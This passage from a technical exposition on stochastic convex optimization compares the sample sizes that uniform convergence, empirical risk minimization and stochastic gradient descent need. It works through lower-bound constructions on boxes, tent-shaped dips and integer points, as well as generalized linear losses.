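(1/m) · Σ [f(x_k; z_k) − f(x*; z_k)] ≤ 1/(2γm) + γ/2.

With γ = 1/√m, the right-hand side is 1/√m. Since the algorithm chooses x_k before seeing z_k, the expected value of f(x_k; z_k) equals that of F(x_k). The algorithm returns the average of the points x_k, and the expected loss at this average is at most the average of the expected losses at the x_k. The expected excess risk of the returned point is therefore at most 1/√m in any dimension, so 10,000 draws are enough to bring it down to 0.01.

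This proof never compares F_S with F, so it needs no covering net. The coin test shows that no algorithm can use fewer than order 1/ε² samples.

Following gradients is not enough alone to give this advantage. According to *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, gradient descent on F_S with common step sizes can do as badly as the worst empirical minimizer. Burla and Livni note that its error returns to order 1/√m when it takes about m² steps of a much smaller size, m^(−3/2).

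### The three sample sizes

Without constants, logarithms and the dependence on δ, the sample sizes on the unit ball are:

| What we want | Samples needed | d = 1,000, ε = 0.01 | d = 10, ε = 0.01 | d = 1,000, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| Every empirical minimizer succeeds | d/ε + 1/ε² | 110,000 | 11,000 | 2,004 |
| Stochastic gradient descent succeeds | 1/ε² | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4 |

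Uniform convergence needs d/(1 + dε) times as many samples as ERM. This ratio is always smaller than both d and 1/ε, so it is large only when the dimension and the accuracy are both high. It is 91 in the first numerical column, 9 in the second, and 2 in the last. A ratio of 2 means little because we are ignoring constants. At any constant accuracy, uniform convergence and ERM both need order d samples, so they differ by at most a constant factor.

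ERM needs 1 + dε times as many samples as stochastic gradient descent. This gap is widest at low accuracy, when ε is large, and nearly disappears when d is much smaller than 1/ε, as in the second numerical column.

We can also compare errors at a fixed sample size m, where they are of order √(d/m) for uniform convergence, d/m + 1/√m for ERM, and 1/√m for stochastic gradient descent. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, noted that some empirical minimizers have an error √d times that of stochastic gradient descent. The new bound shows that this factor applies when m is close to d and shrinks as m grows. For d = 1,000, the factor is about 30 at a thousand samples, 2 at a million, and 1.1 at a hundred million. The uniform convergence error is about 30 times that of stochastic gradient descent at all three sample sizes.

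The gap looks smaller when the proved constants are included. For d = 1,000 and an excess risk of 0.01 with probability 3/4, Carmon and colleagues' formula gives about 780 million samples, and the explicit covering bound gives about 9.4 billion. The ratio is about 12, compared with 91 when the constants are ignored. Neither sample count is a realistic estimate of what ERM needs.

### The logarithm in the original theorem

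Cheng and colleagues give the sample complexity of ERM for fixed δ as exactly of order d/ε + 1/ε², with no logarithm, and cite Carmon and colleagues for the upper bound. The original theorem doesn't prove this, because its dimension term includes a factor of log(40/ε), which Carmon and colleagues kept in the version they published in 2024. Avetisyan and colleagues correctly describe the upper bound as matching the lower bound up to logarithms.

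So in the worst case ERM needs at least order d/ε + 1/ε² samples and at most order d log(1/ε)/ε + 1/ε². The factor log(40/ε) is about 8 at ε = 0.01. It is too small to close the gap with uniform convergence in high dimension, because 1/ε grows much faster than log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. The logarithm comes from covering the ball with a single net at scale ε. Cheng and colleagues removed the corresponding factor for uniform convergence by using many scales, but they don't give a similar argument for ERM with convex losses.

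### Domains other than the Euclidean ball

Carmon and colleagues extended the theorem to any symmetric convex body K, meaning a bounded convex set with nonempty interior that contains −x whenever it contains x. Each such set is the unit ball of some norm, if we include its boundary. Suppose the losses are convex, have Lipschitz constant L in that norm and take values between −c and c. Then the same guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ once

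m ≥ (12cd/ε) · log(3L/ε) + Rad⁻¹(ε/(2L)) + (8c²/ε²) · log(4/δ).

The first term again comes from the net and the curved part. The second measures how hard it is to learn linear functions on K. It uses the same Rademacher complexity as before, but replaces each loss f(x; zᵢ) with a linear function ⟨gᵢ, x⟩, where gᵢ can be any gradient of a loss that is 1-Lipschitz in the given norm.

Rad⁻¹(ε) is the smallest m for which the Rademacher complexity of the linear functions is below ε for every choice of the vectors. Only linear functions appear because the linear part is the only part whose error we have to bound uniformly over x. Using the Rademacher complexity of all convex Lipschitz losses would return the sample-size bound to d/ε² on the Euclidean ball.

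Carmon and colleagues change two steps of the proof. First, they cut off the tangent at x* below −2c, which keeps the curved part between 0 and 4c. Without the cutoff, if c is much smaller than L, the tangent can fall far below −2c even though the loss difference cannot, and the curved part could then be as large as L. Second, they replace Markov's inequality with a concentration inequality for functions that change little when one observation changes. The sample size then depends on δ only through a log(1/δ) factor in the last term, which doesn't involve the dimension.

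How much the theorem improves on uniform convergence depends on the second term:

- On the Euclidean ball it is of order 1/ε², because an average of m unit vectors with random signs has a typical length of at most 1/√m.
- On the set of points whose coordinates have absolute values adding up to at most 1, it is of order log(d)/ε². A linear function on this set is largest at a corner, so the error is the largest of d coordinate errors. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 69,000 without constants, compared with 100,000 for d/ε.
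- On the cube, where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, the coordinate errors add up, and the second term is of order d/ε². Learning the straight part alone then takes as many samples as uniform convergence.

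## Problem classes in which the gap disappears

On a cube, the sample size that Carmon and colleagues' theorem for general domains gives for ERM is no smaller than the one for uniform convergence. Cheng and colleagues showed that no algorithm can succeed with fewer samples on a cube, so a better proof could not lower the bound. They also found other classes of problems in which uniform convergence, ERM and the best algorithm all need the same number of samples, up to a constant factor. Their results use anchored uniform convergence, since random constants would otherwise make m_UC infinite.

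### A hidden corner of a box

Let the domain be a box, in which every coordinate lies between −R and R. Suppose that each loss is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, so moving x changes the loss by at most the largest change in any one coordinate. The losses need not be convex. For δ up to 1/4 and ε up to R/8, all three sample complexities are then of order

R²(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

The upper bound comes from the covering argument with many scales. The lower bound holds even if every loss is linear. To prove it, Cheng and colleagues hide a list b of d signs. Each draw picks one coordinate j at random and tosses a coin whose outcome k is bⱼ with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and −bⱼ otherwise. The loss is −k·xⱼ, and therefore

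F(x) = −(ρ/d) · (b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d).

The minimizer is the corner Rb, where F equals −ρR. Let A be the average of bⱼxⱼ/R over the coordinates, which measures how well x agrees with the hidden signs b. With ρ = 4ε/R, the excess risk at x is 4ε(1 − A), so accuracy ε requires A ≥ 3/4. A corner meets this condition if at least 7/8 of its signs match b.

As in the earlier coin test, finding one sign takes order 1/ρ² tosses. Each draw supplies a toss for only one of the d coordinates, so finding the signs takes order d/ρ² draws in total, or R²d/ε² up to a constant. A rigorous proof uses a random b. Cheng and colleagues show that the expected value of A after m draws is then at most ρ√(2m/d) for any algorithm, which is at most 1/4 if m ≤ R²d/(512ε²). Because A is never below −1, an algorithm that succeeds with probability 3/4 has an expected A of at least (3/4)(3/4) − 1/4 = 5/16, so it needs more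 than R²d/(512ε²) draws.

For d = 1,000, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the proof shows that 19,500 draws are not enough. ERM sets each coordinate by majority vote, and no other rule gets more signs right on average. ERM needs about 830,000 draws, or about 830 per coordinate.

Regularized ERM succeeds on the examples where ERM fails in Feldman's paper and in Burla and Livni's. But in the box, regularization cannot help, because the sample doesn't contain enough information to identify the corner. Stochastic gradient descent is also subject to the bound, because the sample size it needs grows with the square of the distance it may have to move, and the corners of the box are R√d from the center.

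Feldman noted in 2016 that problems on the box need order d/ε² samples. Earlier, *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* proved a lower bound of this order for algorithms that receive only a noisy value and gradient at one chosen point per draw. Avetisyan and colleagues point out that such bounds don't cover algorithms that can access an entire sampled loss. The bound of Cheng and colleagues covers those algorithms.

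Since a linear function on a box is smallest at a corner, restricting the decisions to whole numbers changes nothing if R is a whole number. The upper bound also covers every subset of the box, so any nonconvex problem with both integer and continuous decisions needs no more samples, up to a constant, than a linear problem whose only constraints are bounds on the variables. The lower bound, however, doesn't hold for every subset. On a Euclidean ball of radius R, which fits inside the box, stochastic gradient descent solves convex problems with order R²/ε² samples.

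The lower bound also depends on each draw providing little information. Suppose each draw tosses all d coins and the loss is the average of the d terms −kⱼxⱼ. The losses are still 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm and F is unchanged, but about 830 draws now provide as much information as 830,000 did before.

Like the earlier lower bounds, the agreement does not hold at every sample size for a given distribution. With 8.3 million draws of the original coins, ERM gets almost every sign right and its excess risk is about 0.00001, but the largest error of F_S over the box is still about 0.009.

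### Exponentially many dips

On the Euclidean ball, there is a gap between the three sample complexities for convex Lipschitz losses. Cheng and colleagues proved that the gap closes if the losses can be nonconvex. All three are then of order R²(d + log(1/δ))/ε², the same as on the box.

Their lower bound starts from a set W of points at distance R from the origin, any two of which are at least R apart. As in Feldman's example, W can have exponentially many members. Each w in W is the center of a dip shaped like an upside-down tent, which has depth R/4 at w and rises with slope 1 until it reaches zero at distance R/4, so the dips don't overlap. Each draw contains a random selection of the dips, and the loss is zero outside them. The dip at one hidden point u appears with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and each of the others with probability (1 − ρ)/2, all independently.

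The expected loss is −(1 + ρ)R/8 at u and −(1 − ρ)R/8 at the bottom of every other dip. The difference is ρR/4, which equals 2ε if we set ρ = 8ε/R. Every point outside the hidden dip then has excess risk at least 2ε, so an algorithm that reaches accuracy ε has identified u.

Cheng and colleagues bound the number of draws this takes using Fano's inequality, which relates the error in choosing among many candidates to the information in the data. Identifying one member of W takes about log|W| units of information, which is order d. Each draw supplies at most 4ρ² units, so every algorithm needs order d/ρ² draws, or R²d/ε² up to a constant.

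When d = 600, W can have 10^30 members. If R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden dip appears in 54 percent of draws and every other dip in 46 percent. ERM returns the bottom of the dip that appears most often. If there were only two dips, about 210 draws would be enough to pick the right one with probability 95 percent. With 10^30 dips, 4,000 draws are not enough, because the hidden dip typically appears about 2,160 times and we can expect more than two million others to appear at least as often. With 10,000 draws, ERM finds the hidden dip with probability above 99 percent.

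Accuracy near the minimizer doesn't help here. Even if F_S equaled F exactly throughout the hidden dip, ERM would still choose another dip after 4,000 draws, because F_S is too low at millions of other points. Restricting to points with small excess risk doesn't help either. The bottoms of the other dips are at least R away from u, but they all have an excess risk of exactly 2ε, so a set that contains every point with excess risk up to 2ε still contains all 10^30 candidates.

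Convex losses on a ball cannot have separate dips. If a convex loss equals −R/4 at several points, it is at most −R/4 everywhere between them. In Feldman's convex example, a wrong direction can have as low an empirical loss as the origin only if it is missing from every draw. In the tent example, the loss at a wrong dip is lower than at the hidden dip in 21 percent of draws and higher in 29 percent. The wrong dip can therefore have the lower empirical loss by chance, even after appearing in thousands of draws.

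The gap also requires a convex domain. Suppose we keep Feldman's convex losses but allow only the directions in W as decisions. If one hidden direction appears in the draws slightly less often than the rest, it is the unique minimizer of F. Finding it is the same statistical problem as finding the hidden dip, so every algorithm again needs order d/ε² samples. The origin was a safe choice on the full ball, but the restricted domain excludes it.

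Cheng and colleagues consider the nonconvex result important because many machine learning problems, such as fitting neural networks, are nonconvex. But it is a worst-case result about losses with exponentially many nearly equal dips. If F rises steadily away from x*, peeling can still reduce the required sample size even when F is nonconvex. The result also concerns only sample size, and assumes that ERM can find the global minimum of F_S, which may take far too much computation. Most research on nonconvex stochastic optimization is about finding stationary points or local minima instead.

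### Integer points in a ball

The number of samples in the tent example depends on how many well-separated candidates the domain can hold. Cheng and colleagues reduced that number by allowing only points with integer coordinates in the Euclidean ball of radius R. The losses can still be any 1-Lipschitz functions. For R ≥ 1, let k be the smaller of d and R² rounded down. All three sample complexities are then of order

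R²(H + log(1/δ))/ε², where H = k log(ed/k).

If R² is at least d, then H = d and the rate is the same as for the whole ball. If R² is well below d, the rate is much lower. Each nonzero coordinate of an integer point adds at least 1 to its squared length, so an integer point in the ball has at most R² nonzero coordinates.

For example, let d = 1,000 and R = 2. A feasible point has at most four nonzero coordinates, and there are about 664 billion such points. The logarithm of this number is only about 27, close to H = 4 log(250e), which is about 26. Since the domain is finite, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound are enough, without a net. The anchored error is at most ε at every point, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

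m ≥ (2R²/ε²) · [27.2 + log(2/δ)].

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 24,700 samples. On the whole ball, d = 1,000 replaces H = 26, so the rate for general Lipschitz losses is about 34 times as high.

Uniform convergence becomes easier here, but ERM gains no advantage over it. The lower bound again uses dips, now centered at points with four coordinates equal to +1 or −1 and the rest zero. These points include a subset whose members are all at least 2 apart, and the logarithm of the subset's size is proportional to H. Each dip contains only one feasible point, so the Lipschitz condition hardly restricts how the loss varies from one candidate to another.

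Restricting decisions to whole numbers therefore reduces the sample size in this class, whereas for smooth, strongly convex losses it raises the sample size from order 1/ε to order 1/ε². The strongly convex class is also the only one in Cheng and colleagues' main results where ERM needs fewer samples than uniform convergence.

### Losses that depend on one linear prediction

The three sample complexities can also agree because uniform convergence is easy. A loss is generalized linear if it has the form

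f(x; z) = g(⟨x, a(z)⟩; z) + r(x),

where a(z) is a vector computed from the data, g is convex in its first argument, and r is a convex function that doesn't depend on z. In logistic regression, for instance, a(z) describes a case, ⟨x, a(z)⟩ is the prediction, and g penalizes predictions that disagree with the label. Support vector machines, another standard method for classification, also have this form. Assume that a(z) has length at most 1 and that g has Lipschitz constant L in the prediction.

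Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) proved that the expected largest value of F(x) − F_S(x) over a Euclidean ball of radius R is at most 2LR/√m in any dimension. Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022) restate this bound in *Thinking Outside the Ball*.

The proof reduces the problem to linear functions. The expected largest error is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. Applying the function g to the predictions multiplies the complexity by at most L, and r has no effect because it is not random. The complexity of linear functions on the ball is at most R/√m, as in the earlier bound for the Euclidean ball.

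For generalized linear losses with L = R = 1, 40,000 samples reduce the expected largest error to 0.01 in any dimension. For general convex losses in 1,000 dimensions, uniform convergence to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10 million samples. The missing-coordinate loss isn't generalized linear, because it depends on many coordinates of x separately. Feldman's loss isn't either, because it takes the maximum of exponentially many inner products.

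No algorithm can learn the whole class with fewer than order L²R²/ε² samples, because the coin-test loss 1 − zx is generalized linear. Uniform convergence, ERM and the best algorithm therefore need the same number of samples up to a constant factor, and that number doesn't depend on the dimension d.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why such losses are so common in prediction problems. The loss should fall as the prediction rises for one label and rise with it for the other. For both losses to be convex in x, the prediction essentially has to be both concave and convex in x, and therefore linear. This helps explain why uniform convergence worked so well for convex prediction problems.

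Even here, the bound depends on the domain chosen for the proof. Amir and colleagues studied unconstrained gradient descent on F_S, stopped after a limited number of steps. Uniform convergence on a ball around the origin large enough to contain the output gives a sample size of order 1/ε⁴. They showed that the output stays close to the point that gradient descent would reach on F itself, so the proof can instead use a ball of constant radius around that point. This reduces the sample size to order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and the algorithm doesn't need the ball's location as input.

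Curvature can open the gap again. If r is strongly convex with curvature μ, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a bound of the form

F(x) − F(x*) ≤ 2[F_S(x) − F_S(x̂)] + C · L² log(1/δ)/(μm)

for all x at once, with a constant C. ERM then needs only order L²/(με) samples for a fixed δ, while uniform convergence still needs order L²R²/ε². With L = R = 1, μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these are 1,000 and 10,000. The allowed solver error is proportional to ε, not to ε² as for general strongly convex losses.

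### When to expect a gap

ERM may need far fewer samples than uniform convergence if the losses and the domain are convex, or if F keeps rising with distance from x*, because large errors at points far from x* may then be harmless. But if distant points can be nearly as good as x* and their losses can vary independently, as in the tent example, F_S has to be accurate at all of them, so the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of well-separated candidates.

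Even with convex losses, the direction of the optimum x* may be hard to learn. One can check this by replacing each loss with its tangent at x* and finding how many samples it takes to estimate the average of these linear functions over the whole domain. On the Euclidean unit ball it takes order 1/ε² samples, so a gap is still possible in high dimension. On the box, when each draw contains a coin toss for only one coordinate, it takes order d/ε² samples, and no algorithm can learn with fewer. The number depends on the data as well as the domain, since the factor d disappears if each draw contains a toss for every coordinate.

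If x affects the random part of each loss only through one inner product with a data vector, and both vectors have bounded length, uniform convergence already gives a sample size of order 1/ε² in any dimension. ERM can then improve on that order only if F has some further property, such as curvature near x*.

The shop's stocking problem passes this last check because the cost depends on the order quantity x and the demand D only through x − D and D. If demand can have any distribution, uniform convergence and ERM both need on the order of 1/ε² days of records. If demand has density at least p near the best order quantity, F has curvature at least (b + h)p there, so for small ε, ERM needs only on the order of 1/ε days, while uniform convergence still needs on the order of 1/ε².
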